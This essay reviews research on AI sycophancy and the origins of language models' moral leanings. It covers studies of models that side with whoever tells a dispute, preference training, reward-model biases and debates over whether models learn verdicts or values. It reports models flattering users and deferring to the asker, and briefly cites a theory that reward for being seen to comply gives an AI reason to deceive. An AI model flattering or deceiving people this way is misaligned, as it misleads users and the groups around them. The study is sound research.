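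However, models don't agree with everything users say. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a model on opposite opinions about the same topic, with 20 trials for each. On cats versus dogs, the model agreed with one side 100% of the time and the other 95%. On vegetarianism it agreed with one side 85% of the time and never with the other, and on remote work the rates were 100% and 10%. It agreed with the user on matters of taste but favored one side on several more contested questions, where a model that always sided with the user would have agreed with both.

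### Majorities and attributed sources

If a model has learned to coordinate with others, the number of people on each side should affect its verdict. Wang and Koch (2026) tested this in *Beyond Sycophancy* by having models choose a position from 1 to 7 on 78 moral dilemmas. They compared older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-2.5, with newer ones, such as GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

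In one experiment, researchers took a position that the model had not favoured and attributed it to different sources. GPT-4o came to prefer that position over its original answer 91% of the time when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier answer, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. The position was the same each time, so the 27-point difference between the user and another AI is fairly direct evidence that GPT-4o deferred to the person asking, though it deferred even more to its own supposed earlier answer. The differences were much smaller in the five newer models, which came to prefer the position only 12% to 42% of the time when it was presented as their own earlier answer.

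In another experiment, seven of the models each discussed a dilemma with three peers, copies of the same model with assigned positions. The two least capable models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence steadily as more peers opposed them. The five more capable models held their positions when two peers disagreed and one agreed, and three of the five were more confident in that case than when all three peers agreed. When all three peers disagreed, the less capable models gave up their initial position in 91.5% of trials and the more capable ones in 41.5%.

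Wang and Koch describe two peers against one as majority opposition, but counting the model itself, the group is evenly divided. An onlooker who cared only about avoiding an even split would switch sides, but the capable models moved towards the group, if at all, only when no peer agreed with them. This looks more like human conformity than a strategy for uniting onlookers, since psychologists have found that people resist a majority more easily with a single ally. However, a split had no bad consequences in the experiment. The peers also gave arguments as well as positions, so a model facing three arguments against its view and none for it had a reason to reconsider apart from any pressure to conform.

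### When each party has an adviser

It is easier to establish how sycophancy affects users than why models are sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Science, March 2026), Myra Cheng and her colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. After advice from a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they had been right in an interpersonal conflict, and less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. They still trusted the sycophantic models more.

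The participants only stated their intentions, and some might have apologised the next day anyway. But the comparison was randomised, so the advice caused the difference. The policy discussions in Naveed and Fain's study had somewhat similar results. The four versions of GPT-5.4-mini didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but participants lost confidence in 14% of discussions with the strictest version and 4% of those with the default one.

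This makes Ben less likely to apologise and Anna less likely to let the matter drop, so their eight friends have a longer quarrel to deal with. The friends may also ask the chatbot for advice. Suppose four have heard the story from Anna and four from Ben, and each types in what they heard and follows the verdict. If the chatbot clears whichever flatmate told the story, the friends split four to four, as they would have by following their friendships, but each now believes that an impartial judge agrees with them.

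ELEPHANT's figures give a rough idea of how often this might happen. At the average rates, the verdicts would put all eight friends on the same side in 38% of disputes and split them evenly in 53%, with no usable verdict in the rest. GPT-5's verdicts would put them on the same side in 75% and split them in 23%. Real groups should do better, because friends talk to one another, hear both versions, and could give the chatbot both accounts at once.

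A human adviser has a reason to be careful that a chatbot lacks. Cheng and colleagues note that a friend who gives advice about a conflict may weigh loyalty against the consequences for mutual acquaintances. The chatbot loses nothing when the group divides. Even if it learned its verdicts from people who did have something to lose, nothing in the conversation prompts it to consider the rest of the group.

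### When everyone has the same adviser

If everyone instead consulted one model that always gave the same verdict on a dispute, whoever asked, the model would solve the onlookers' problem better than any rule they could remember. All eight friends would back the same flatmate, provided each knew that the others would consult the model and follow it. As with DeScioli and Kurzban's rules, this would work even if the verdict were foolish.

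If some verdicts are better than others, that unity can make the group less accurate. Suppose each friend, judging alone, would pick the right side 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of the eight would then be right about 87% of the time, with a coin toss to settle ties. If all eight follow one model that is right 70% of the time, so is the group, and nobody dissents when the model is wrong.

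A shared model would also repeat any bias it has in every dispute. Cheng and colleagues found that some models were more affirming when a post mentioned a husband or boyfriend than when it mentioned a wife or girlfriend. If one friend had a small bias of this kind, another friend's bias might offset it. But if everybody followed the same model, its bias would decide close cases the same way in every couple's circle of friends, and the same kind of person would keep losing, as happens when onlookers side with whoever has higher status.

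At present, two people who ask the same model about a dispute can get different verdicts, depending on who tells the story, what job they seem to have and whether they use the app. People in a dispute would have good reason to compete over the wording of the question, and to ask again until they got the answer they wanted. A company could reduce this by instructing its model to be stricter, as the results for GPT-5.4-mini suggest. But whoever writes those instructions would influence millions of private quarrels, and people who kept losing them would have a reason to fight over the instructions too.

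## Do models get their moral leanings from feedback or from earlier training?

A chatbot that clears both Anna and Ben reveals something about moral feedback only if it learned to do so from feedback. It may have learned this before any rater compared its answers, because preference training comes after pretraining and instruction tuning and adjusts the leanings the model already has.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula for the ideal result of this adjustment:

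P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(β × r(answer))

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", r is the reward model's score, and β is larger when developers set a smaller penalty for drifting from the earlier model. Suppose β is 1 and a model can answer only "Ben was wrong" or "Ben did nothing wrong". Suppose also that 73% of raters prefer the first answer, which makes its score 1 point higher than the second's.

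| Chance of "Ben was wrong" before preference training | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 96% |

Only the model that started at 50% ends up matching the raters. The model that started at 90% becomes even more one-sided, although the raters were more divided than it was. Real training only approximates the formula, but the formula shows why researchers can't treat a finished model's verdicts as the raters' verdicts. They need to test a model at each stage of training to separate the effect of feedback from that of earlier training.

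### Sycophancy at each stage

Few developers release the intermediate versions of their models. Yang and colleagues used three models whose developers do: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They ran three sycophancy tests on the version of each model from each training stage.

In the first test, a user disputes the model's correct answers to maths and medical questions, and the score is how often the model switches to a wrong answer. In the second, a fictional user describes their opinions before asking for the model's view, so 50% would mean that the model agreed and disagreed equally often. The third is ELEPHANT, scored here on written answers, for example on how often they reassure the user or avoid clear advice. These are the averages across the three models:

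| Test | Pretraining | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| ELEPHANT | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

In all nine comparisons (three tests on three models), the instruction-tuned version reached at least 92% of the preference-trained version's score. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The biggest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, came from a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

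Tülu 3 rose from 85% to 92% on the opinion test with preference training, so its instruction-tuned version already had 92% of the later level. That ratio slightly understates the effect of preference training, because 50% is neutral on the test. If we count only agreement above 50%, the ratio is 83%.

The ELEPHANT average also leaves out the share of vague or hedged answers, which rose sharply in two models. On posts where Reddit had blamed the poster, preference training increased that share from 66% to 84% in OLMo 3 and from 67% to 83% in Tülu 3, but lowered it from 73% to 69% in SmolLM3. Human commenters were vague only 4% of the time. Preference training may therefore soften a model's blame more than it changes whom the model blames.

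Yang and colleagues also repeated the test in which each party to a dispute asks for a verdict. The table gives the share of disputes in which the model cleared both parties.

| Stage | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 98.6% | 76.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 71.0% | 81.1% | 97.5% |
| Preference training | 47.0% | 87.6% | 99.4% |
| Final version | 60.5% | 87.5% | 99.7% |

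We can learn little about judgment from the pretraining row because, as Yang and colleagues warn, the pretrained versions gave almost the same label whatever the post said. SmolLM3 nearly always blamed the poster, and OLMo 3 nearly always cleared the poster. The finished Tülu 3 has the same problem, since it cleared 99.4% of the posters whom the crowd had blamed. A model that clears everybody will clear both parties to every dispute, even if it has no tendency to side with whoever is asking.

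SmolLM3's results are more informative. Its rate rose sharply after instruction tuning, then fell by 24 points after preference training. Part of the fall may come from unusable answers, which rose from 11% to 17% on posts where the crowd had blamed the poster. Still, if raters' choices were the main source of the habit, we would expect preference training to raise the rate.

### Preference data that reward flattery

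The preference data suggest a larger role for feedback. Cheng and colleagues applied ELEPHANT's measures to datasets of preferred and rejected answers, and found that the datasets reward answers that protect the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others.

Yang and colleagues found something similar by a different method. They gave each model 450 questions from users who had stated an opinion, and recorded how its internal activity differed between answers that agreed with the user and answers that disagreed. They then measured how far each training example shifted the model's activity in the direction of agreement. In the preference data for all three models, the preferred answers shifted it further in that direction, on average, than the rejected ones.

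These findings are compatible with the small effect of preference training. A comparison can only teach a model about how two answers differ. If both answers reassure the user, the rater's choice doesn't train the model to reassure people more or less. A model that already clears both parties in 97.5% of disputes also has little room to become more sycophantic on that test.

Yang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning probably exposes models to more sycophancy than preference tuning does. For two of the three models, the instruction examples scored about as high for sycophancy as the preference data, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them. But the score may partly reflect a cheerful tone. The top-scoring dataset for Tülu 3 consists of maths problems, including one about how much Mr. Johnson will spend on taking three children to the pool. Yang and colleagues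 note that high-scoring datasets often contain named people and words such as "glad".

The boundary between the stages is also less clear than it looks in the tables. Many of the example answers for instruction tuning were written by larger models that had already been through preference training, so human feedback on one model could reach the next as examples to imitate. And some preference data may not record anyone's preferences. Judging by its name, one of SmolLM3's two preference datasets pairs answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a very small one, and if the larger model's answer always counts as preferred, no rater chose between them.

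### Reward models don't start blank

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it has leanings before it is trained on any comparisons. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

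The same pattern appeared in ten leading reward models across 54 versions of the question. On average, five of the ten top-scoring answers from Gemma-based models concerned relationships, and none concerned individual achievement or freedom. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned individual achievement or freedom. The underlying language models already differed in this way after pretraining.

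Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed early in training but did not close. When the researchers varied the amount of data, closing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even with that many, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two.

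The words a model prefers are only weak evidence of how it would judge Ben, and some of the differences between models may not reflect values at all. For example, Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty higher than Llama-based models did, both as "the greatest thing ever" and as "the worst thing ever". This looks more like a preference for the words than approval of loyalty. In contrast, the models that ranked words about care higher as the greatest thing ranked them lower as the worst thing, as we would expect if the models differed in how much they favoured care.

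Reward models may also match some people's opinions better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. Some models matched people better overall than others did, but the order of 60 social groups from best to worst matched was fairly similar across models (average correlation 0.67). The models' scores best matched the answers of people from the South with less formal education.

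This similarity could come from shared pretraining text. It could also come from shared preference data, since three of the seven models have the same developer. Or the models may give every option nearly the same score, which would make them look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. The models matched groups with more extreme politics less well, which fits this last explanation.

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested whether reward models recognise unstated social norms. Each test item described a situation and two actions, one that followed a norm and one that broke it. Five leading reward models scored the norm-following action higher in 88% to 95% of cases. The models have clearly learned many norms, but the study doesn't show whether they learned them from feedback or from earlier training.

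The same five models all favoured sentences that fitted gender stereotypes over sentences that contradicted them. On race, four favoured the sentences that contradicted the stereotype, and the fifth was neutral. In a wider set of 16 reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the reverse. The models seem to have learned which particular stereotypes people condemn, or which ones their developers worked on, since a general concern for treating people fairly should cover gender as well as race. The family of the underlying language model predicted stereotype avoidance better than a reward model's benchmark rank did, which again suggests that earlier training matters. But model families also differ in age and in the preference data developers used with them.

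### Moral judgments without moral feedback

If pretrained models already contain moral judgments, researchers should be able to extract them without showing the models any human labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tried this with four pretrained models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. Their method gives random "true" or "false" labels to a few moral claims, then labels more claims and revises earlier labels. It searches for a consistent set of labels, each of which the model can easily predict from the others.

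For every model, the resulting labels matched the crowd's on at least 81% of a sample of 2,024 everyday moral claims. Chatbot versions of the models matched the crowd less often when simply asked. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, the method raised the accuracy of the pretrained Mistral 7B from 67% to 96%. So these models had learned a great deal about people's moral verdicts before any preference training.

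Despite the paper's title, this is stronger evidence of knowledge of verdicts than of values. The researchers scored the labels by how well they agreed with crowds. The method looks for labels that form a consistent pattern, so it would also find a rule that everyone cites even if nobody cared about it. Some of the ETHICS scenarios are old Reddit posts, so the pretraining data may even have included the posts and their verdicts.

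The method worked less well for judging which of two situations is more pleasant, the part of ETHICS closest to welfare. Llama 8B improved only from 52% to 60%. The format may partly explain this, since Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that a 70-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on such pairs rose from 42% to 69% when the prompt explicitly asked for a pleasant situation. The smaller improvement therefore may not mean that pretraining teaches rules better than it teaches what is good for people.

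At least one moral leaning seems to arise after pretraining. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that chatbots show an even stronger omission effect (leniency towards harm by inaction) than people do. According to a preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the first study compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good, but in moral dilemmas they usually recommended doing nothing.

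Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", but people did not. A model with this bias might advise against reporting a colleague if the user asks "Should I report it?", and against staying silent if the user asks "Should I keep quiet?" A later version of the preprint replicated both biases with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. It also compared models with and without fine-tuning, and concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots. The published abstract, which Ethical Psychology (2025) reproduces, more cautiously refers to "some evidence" for this.

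Fine-tuning can include both instruction tuning and preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of raters' choices. The paper, as quoted by 404 Media, suggests that lay people's and developers' intuitions "can be a bad guide to moral AI". But a company that trains its chatbot to refuse risky requests might produce both biases by accident, even if no rater preferred inaction. The stronger omission effect is therefore weak evidence that models have learned to choose sides the way human onlookers do.

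### Public moral talk in pretraining text

If a model's moral leanings come largely from pretraining, private ratings matter less than they seemed to. The model could still have learned either values or ways of taking sides, because the pretraining text could express either. OLMo 3's pretraining data, for instance, include a huge collection of web pages. Most moral argument on the web is public. People write it to defend themselves, support friends, impress readers or win converts, and other users reward some of it with votes and likes.

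The pull to agree with others could therefore be stronger in pretraining text than in a contractor's private ratings. Private feedback wouldn't necessarily moderate a lean learned from such text, because only feedback that favors the opposite judgment would reduce it. In the earlier example, raters who preferred "Ben was wrong" by only 73% to 27% still pushed a model from 90% to 96%.

A model pretrained to predict text can use the context to learn that Anna's friends blame Ben and Ben's friends blame Anna, instead of averaging the two views as a reward model with a single score does. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to answer as one speaker, usually an obliging assistant talking to a user. This may be why ELEPHANT scores rose most at that stage, although Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

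None of these studies shows how the largest models acquired their leanings. Yang and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Christian and colleagues' training experiments used models with 2 or 3 billion. Inherited differences might be weaker in the largest models if their developers use far more preference data, but they might be stronger, since the difference between the Llama and Gemma language models generally grew with size, up to 70 billion parameters. Outsiders would need the intermediate versions and training data of the largest models to find out which effect is larger.

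## Is learning how people judge different from learning what they value?

A model that can predict how most people would judge Ben, whether it learned from raters or from web text, may still not have learned what they value. Some researchers worry that people's verdicts follow conventions few of them would choose. Expressivists can reply that accepting a norm is part of valuing, so the gap between how people judge and what they value is smaller. Others think developers should want models to learn norms anyway. Three cases make these answers easier to compare.

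- A group condemns a harmless act. In a story by Jonathan Haidt, an adult brother and sister secretly sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. Many readers insist that this was wrong but can't say why.
- A group approves of a harmful custom. In slaveholding societies, many free people considered slavery acceptable.
- A situation arises that no rule covers. Ben has an AI assistant that answers his messages. It promises Anna that he will stay in for the plumber, but Ben never sees the exchange and goes to work. Anna wants him to pay the call-out fee.

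### Can a model learn people's values and still be wrong?

If raters condemn the siblings mainly because they expect everyone else to, a reward model could learn how they judge well enough to predict their verdicts, but infer the opposite of what they value. This can happen in the label model when the pull to agree is strong.

A verdict can fail to reflect what a person cares about, and even when it does reflect it, what the person cares about can be bad. Slave owners cared about keeping slaves and accepted real losses to do so, which makes this one of their values in the working sense. A model could have learned that value perfectly and still have been disastrously wrong.

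Evolutionary debunking arguments mainly concern whether our values are any good. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains them with a story about a pill. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. The moral version claims that natural selection shaped many of our values and that natural selection doesn't track moral truth. If both claims are correct, our values are unjustified unless something else supports them.

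Side-taking theory would strengthen this argument. If opposite rules coordinate onlookers equally well, evolution could have made people confident in whichever rule their group happened to adopt.

Some debunking arguments target all moral values. Dale and Saad point out that such an argument would leave developers with nothing to aim for. Telling a model to follow whichever moral theory is true wouldn't avoid this problem, because choosing that goal is itself a value judgment and just as suspect.

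Narrower debunking arguments are more useful. For example, philosophers have tried to debunk the desire for retribution and the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Similarly, if disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, it gives little reason to condemn the siblings, who had almost no chance of conceiving.

The approach works less well for slavery. We can debunk the owners' approval by pointing out that it served their interests, but side-taking theory would also give us reason to doubt the abolitionists' condemnation. An argument from origins could therefore lower our confidence in both without favouring either. It helps even less with Ben's assistant, because people have no evolved response to such a situation. They have only intuitions about promises, which they might extend to it in different ways.

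Dale and Saad also worry about AI systems that take debunking too far. Developers might train a model to reject bias against other species because the bias has tribal origins. The model might then reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason.

### What a capacity evolved for and what it is about

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Colour vision may have helped our ancestors find ripe fruit, but we also see the colours of things that aren't fruit. Moral judgment could likewise have evolved to get onlookers to take the same side and still be about promises, cruelty or fairness.

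Dale and Saad don't commit this fallacy, since they conclude only that a debunked belief is unjustified, not that it is false. But in their example, the pill is the only source of the belief. If you later looked up baobabs in a botany book, your belief would no longer depend on the pill. Beliefs about slavery also have other sources, since people have argued about it, listened to those who escaped from it and seen what happened after it ended.

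Defenders of the broadest debunking arguments can reply that evolution also shaped the values people use to weigh such evidence. Dale and Saad consider these the least plausible debunking arguments, partly because rejecting an argument may be more reasonable than giving up most of what one believes.

Debunking also can't show that verdicts don't accurately reflect values. Parents love their children partly because evolution favoured parents who did, but that doesn't make the love less real. To find out whether a rater cares about broken promises, we need to know what affects the rater's verdict now. For example, we need to know whether it would change if the rater expected everyone else to excuse Ben.

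*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online essay, uses origins for the opposite purpose, to define the "human values" that an AI should learn. It offers this as an alternative to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should aim for what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In a comment below the essay, its author writes that human values "have a well-understood source". But researchers have rival accounts of why moral judgment evolved, which suggests that they don't understand the source that well. And if side-taking theory is correct, an AI that knew the source still couldn't infer from it which rules to follow.

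Social pressures can also shape values within a lifetime. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, calls morality "in large part a status game" in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Dai adds that people rarely discuss this because admitting that you hold a value to win status lowers your status. Dai suspects that this obstacle may remain despite any technical or philosophical progress.

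If Dai is right, some raters may condemn the siblings because it is an easy way to look decent, and they wouldn't say so if asked. Opposite views can also earn people status at different times. Defending slavery once earned respect in many circles, and opposing it later earned respect in most. A model trained in either period would have learned which view won approval, but the labels would not have shown that one view was better. Still, people who first oppose slavery to win respect may come to care about ending it.

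### Values that depend on approval

A theory from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes approval harder to distinguish from value. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes proposes that the brain has an "Approval Reward", which makes us feel good when someone we are paying attention to seems pleased with us. The reward then extends to people we only imagine, so we can feel proud of following a norm even when we are alone. On this theory, the desires people endorse as their own are roughly those that would impress their "friends and idols" if those people could read minds.

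Byrnes contrasts this with an engineer who secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting the engineer to notice its good behaviour, which would also give it a reason to deceive. People's reward depends on their thoughts and plans as well as their visible behaviour, so they come to want to be the kind of person who follows the rules.

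This creates a difficulty for the working sense of value, under which a person values something if they would make a sacrifice for it when nobody is watching. Someone who keeps promises in private because it makes them proud meets this condition, even though the pride comes from imagining an audience. In the experiments by Jordan and Rand, concern for reputation seemed to affect even anonymous punishment. If Byrnes is right, this concern helps to create people's values, so removing it wouldn't uncover a purer set.

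The theory is still a sketch, and Byrnes acknowledges that researchers haven't worked out exactly how the reward works. It may also be too flexible. Admiration for a preacher could explain why an abolitionist opposed slavery when all the neighbours approved of it, but one could explain almost any other value by finding a suitable person to have been admired.

Byrnes thinks language models show some of the same behaviour because they imitate people, but takes no position on whether that behaviour would last as models become more capable. A model could learn that people call incest wrong without acquiring whatever leads people to avoid it in private.

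### Does a model learn how people correct themselves?

According to expressivists, a rater who sincerely condemns the siblings accepts a norm against what they did. Accepting the norm is part of valuing something, so there may be no separate value behind it for a model to fail to learn.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, suggest how such a norm can survive without reasons. They distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which people follow but can't put precisely into words. They argue that well-established implicit norms still guide people in private and are hard to dislodge by argument. This could explain why readers still condemn the siblings after running out of reasons. If so, many of those verdicts are sincere and not mainly caused by a pull to agree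 with others.

The expressivist answer doesn't cover raters who condemn the siblings only because they expect others to, since those raters copy a norm without accepting it. The answer also leaves sincere verdicts open to criticism. Quasi-realists hold that people can be mistaken by their own improved standards. To learn what people value in this fuller sense, a model would have to learn how they correct their verdicts as well as what they currently think.

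Verdicts alone reveal little about what people value. A dataset of 1,000 labels that call slavery acceptable would not show how many of the raters would change their minds after reading an account by someone who had escaped, or whether they would consider the change an improvement. Pretraining text is more informative because it includes arguments, apologies and stories about people who changed their minds. Comparisons between two explanations are also more informative because they show which reasons raters find convincing, although raters may sometimes prefer a reason that merely sounds good.

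Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that adjusting to feedback is not moral reflection. A military drone may get better at sparing medics because its training rewards this. To reflect morally in Lu's sense, it would have to examine its own moral framework and revise it if it found an inconsistency. Lu thinks current language models can't work out for themselves which principles they should follow.

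Lu also holds that we should identify such abilities by what a system can do rather than by how it works inside. The case against current models is hard to reconcile with this, since it relies largely on the fact that they generate moral judgments by predicting text. Children learn morality partly from praise and blame, yet they can still learn to notice when their principles conflict. We can better determine whether a model has learned to do so by testing it than by describing its training.

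Even if a model learned how people correct their views, the corrected views might still conflict. Althaus warns in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that malevolence and ideological fanaticism might survive idealised reflection. A fanatical defender of slavery might interpret every new fact as further support for slavery. The model would then have to decide whose standards to use, and it couldn't learn that just by studying how each person revises their own views.

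### Are norms a better target?

Perhaps developers shouldn't try to recover raters' personal values at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that raters usually make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, such as whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they personally want. The raters' choices are evidence about a standard, just as a dog show judge's marks are evidence about the breed standard rather than the judge's own taste in dogs.

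Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, and that everyone affected should have a say in those standards. The standards don't always have to match what most people prefer. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could have a veto. If most raters fail to notice certain kinds of discrimination, developers could give more weight to the people it harms.

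This describes much preference training more accurately, but raters still have a reason to agree with each other. A rater deciding whether an answer is harmful can guess what others will say and say the same, just as a judge at a dog show can copy the other judges.

Leibo and colleagues go further and reject the idea that societies rest on a hidden core of shared values that an AI could discover. They argue that people disagree deeply but can live together because they have norms, courts and other ways of settling conflicts. An AI should therefore learn what is appropriate in each setting and behave differently when, for instance, helping to write comedy than when answering customer complaints. When developers have to choose one policy for everyone, they should try to keep the people who lose out engaged in society.

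Much of this resembles side-taking theory, since both treat norms as partly arbitrary ways to limit conflict. Leibo and colleagues also explain moral talk in a similar way. On their view, to call an act moral is to claim that the community approves of it, which puts pressure on listeners to do it. Stevenson's objection to defining "good" as "approved by most people" also applies to this view. It implies that the first people to call slavery immoral, in a society that accepted it, were saying something false about their community, but they do not seem to have been making that mistake. Leibo and colleagues could reply that these people were trying to change what the community approved of, but then calling slavery immoral was not simply a report of what the community approved of.

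Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, look for norms in the agreements people would reach if they could bargain fairly and with full information. Real bargaining takes a lot of time and resources, so they suggest that an AI should choose among shortcuts. It can apply a precedent or a rule, simulate the negotiation, or consider what would happen if everyone followed a given rule. They describe instruction tuning and preference training as ways of applying precedents, because the model is given cases with judgments attached and trained to produce the judgment that fits the closest case.

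This approach is most helpful in the case of Ben's assistant, where the closest precedents conflict. "People must keep their promises" favours Anna, while "nobody is bound by a promise they didn't make" favours Ben. Some people would stop using assistants if every assistant's promise bound its owner, but nobody could rely on assistants' messages if none did.

Levine and colleagues suggest that one way to score an arrangement is to multiply together each person's gain compared with not cooperating, a method from the mathematician John Nash. The table uses invented gains for Anna and Ben.

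| Rule for promises made by an assistant | Anna's gain | Ben's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They always bind the owner | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| They never bind the owner | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| They bind once the owner confirms them | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |

Adding the gains produces a tie between the first and last rules. Multiplying them puts the last rule ahead, because both flatmates do reasonably well under it. The AI must also consider the effort of finding this rule. If the effort of simulating the bargain counts as 5, the net benefit is 15. Applying the precedent that promises always bind might take an effort of only 1, but the net benefit is 7. Simulating the bargain is better than applying the precedent unless it takes an effort of more than 13.

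The calculation depends on how much each flatmate would gain, which depends on what they care about. Developers therefore still have to learn people's values before they can use bargaining to combine them.

Existing verdicts also may not record past bargains. Many customs were first imposed by force, and on the side-taking account, some rules survive only because onlookers expect one another to follow them. A precedent may show that people once agreed on a rule, but not that the rule benefited them all.

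### The reformer

Suppose developers had trained a chatbot in 1750 on the verdicts of free people in a slaveholding colony. The chatbot would have called slavery acceptable, and its reward model would probably have given an abolitionist's answer a low score. If many people had relied on the chatbot, it would have made abolitionists' task harder. This is a serious problem for any proposal to train models on current norms. Leibo and colleagues themselves give slavery as an example of behaviour that people once considered appropriate and now find abhorrent, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive.

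Learning values instead of verdicts would not necessarily have helped, because many of the free colonists really did want slavery to continue. The developers' worst mistake would have been to leave out enslaved people, some of whom risked their lives to escape. Including them would have greatly changed both the verdicts and the values in the data.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' requirement that everyone affected take part would have addressed this. But a slaveholding society wouldn't have met the requirement, because it denied that enslaved people had a right to take part. Developers in that society would have had to get the requirement from somewhere other than the norms of their time.

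The bargaining approach has a similar difficulty, because its result depends on where the bargain starts. Suppose an enslaved person would gain 100 from abolition and the owner would lose 10. If the bargain starts from slavery, the owner would lose by agreeing to abolition and will refuse. If it starts with both people free, one of them would lose 100 by agreeing to slavery and will refuse. Levine and colleagues exclude coerced agreements, which rules out starting from slavery, but this exclusion is a moral standard they bring to the bargain, not a result of it.

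A better reply from defenders of norms is that reformers usually draw on norms their society already accepts. Many abolitionists appealed to Christian teachings that slave owners also professed. A model that had learned those teachings, along with a norm of applying principles consistently, might have found the case against slavery even in a society that mostly approved of it. To do so, it would have had to treat that society's verdicts on slavery as open to question. Leibo and colleagues similarly note that demands for reform can come from people's sense of what is appropriate, not only from calculations of costs and benefits.

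A model also can't assume that dissenters are right, since fanatics dissent too. It could describe both the prevailing norm and the arguments against it, which fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal of an assistant that leaves hard choices to the user. That would be sensible in a dispute about Ben's assistant, but a chatbot that stayed neutral about slavery would have failed enslaved people.

### Where the answers part

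Part of the disagreement is over the word "value". Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, consider it overused in AI research and distinguish judgments of right and wrong from judgments of good and bad. An act is either right or wrong, but an outcome can be neutral or only slightly better than another. A reward comes in degrees, so it can represent how good something is but not, directly, whether it is right.

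A single reward can also leave out the reasons behind a judgment. In an example from Knoks and Slavkovik, someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. The rescue is right, but the promise still counts for something, which is why the person may feel a need to apologise. A model that learned only a high score for the rescue would have no record of the promise.

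Readers of the sibling case can accept that nothing bad happened and still judge the act wrong. That verdict expresses a value if "value" includes norms that people sincerely accept, but not if it refers only to what people consider good or bad. Two people could therefore agree about everything the readers feel, say and do, and still disagree about whether the verdict expresses a value.

Other differences would affect what a model says.

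| What the model learned | The siblings | Slavery | Ben's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current verdicts | Condemns them | Approves | Follows the closest precedent |
| What raters care about | Condemns them if raters mind the act itself | Depends on whether enslaved people are among the raters | Compares Anna's loss with Ben's |
| How raters correct themselves | Depends on whether raters think a verdict needs a reason | Opposes it if raters would, on reflection, apply their principles to everyone | Asks what promises are for |
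| Terms that everyone affected could accept | Probably excuses them | Opposes it if the bargain starts with everyone free | Asks whether Ben confirmed the promise |

Calling current verdicts "values" doesn't change what the model will say about slavery. The choice between learning how people judge and learning what they value matters, and it depends partly on facts that researchers can investigate, such as how far raters' verdicts follow their expectations of others and whether some affected groups are missing from the data.

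Some deeper philosophical disagreements may matter less in practice. Suppose a society would still approve of slavery even after its members had done all the reflection and learning they would consider an improvement. A moral realist, who believes in moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, can say that the society is mistaken. An expressivist who opposes slavery will also say this, to express their own standards. They disagree about what makes the society mistaken, but they could train the same model.

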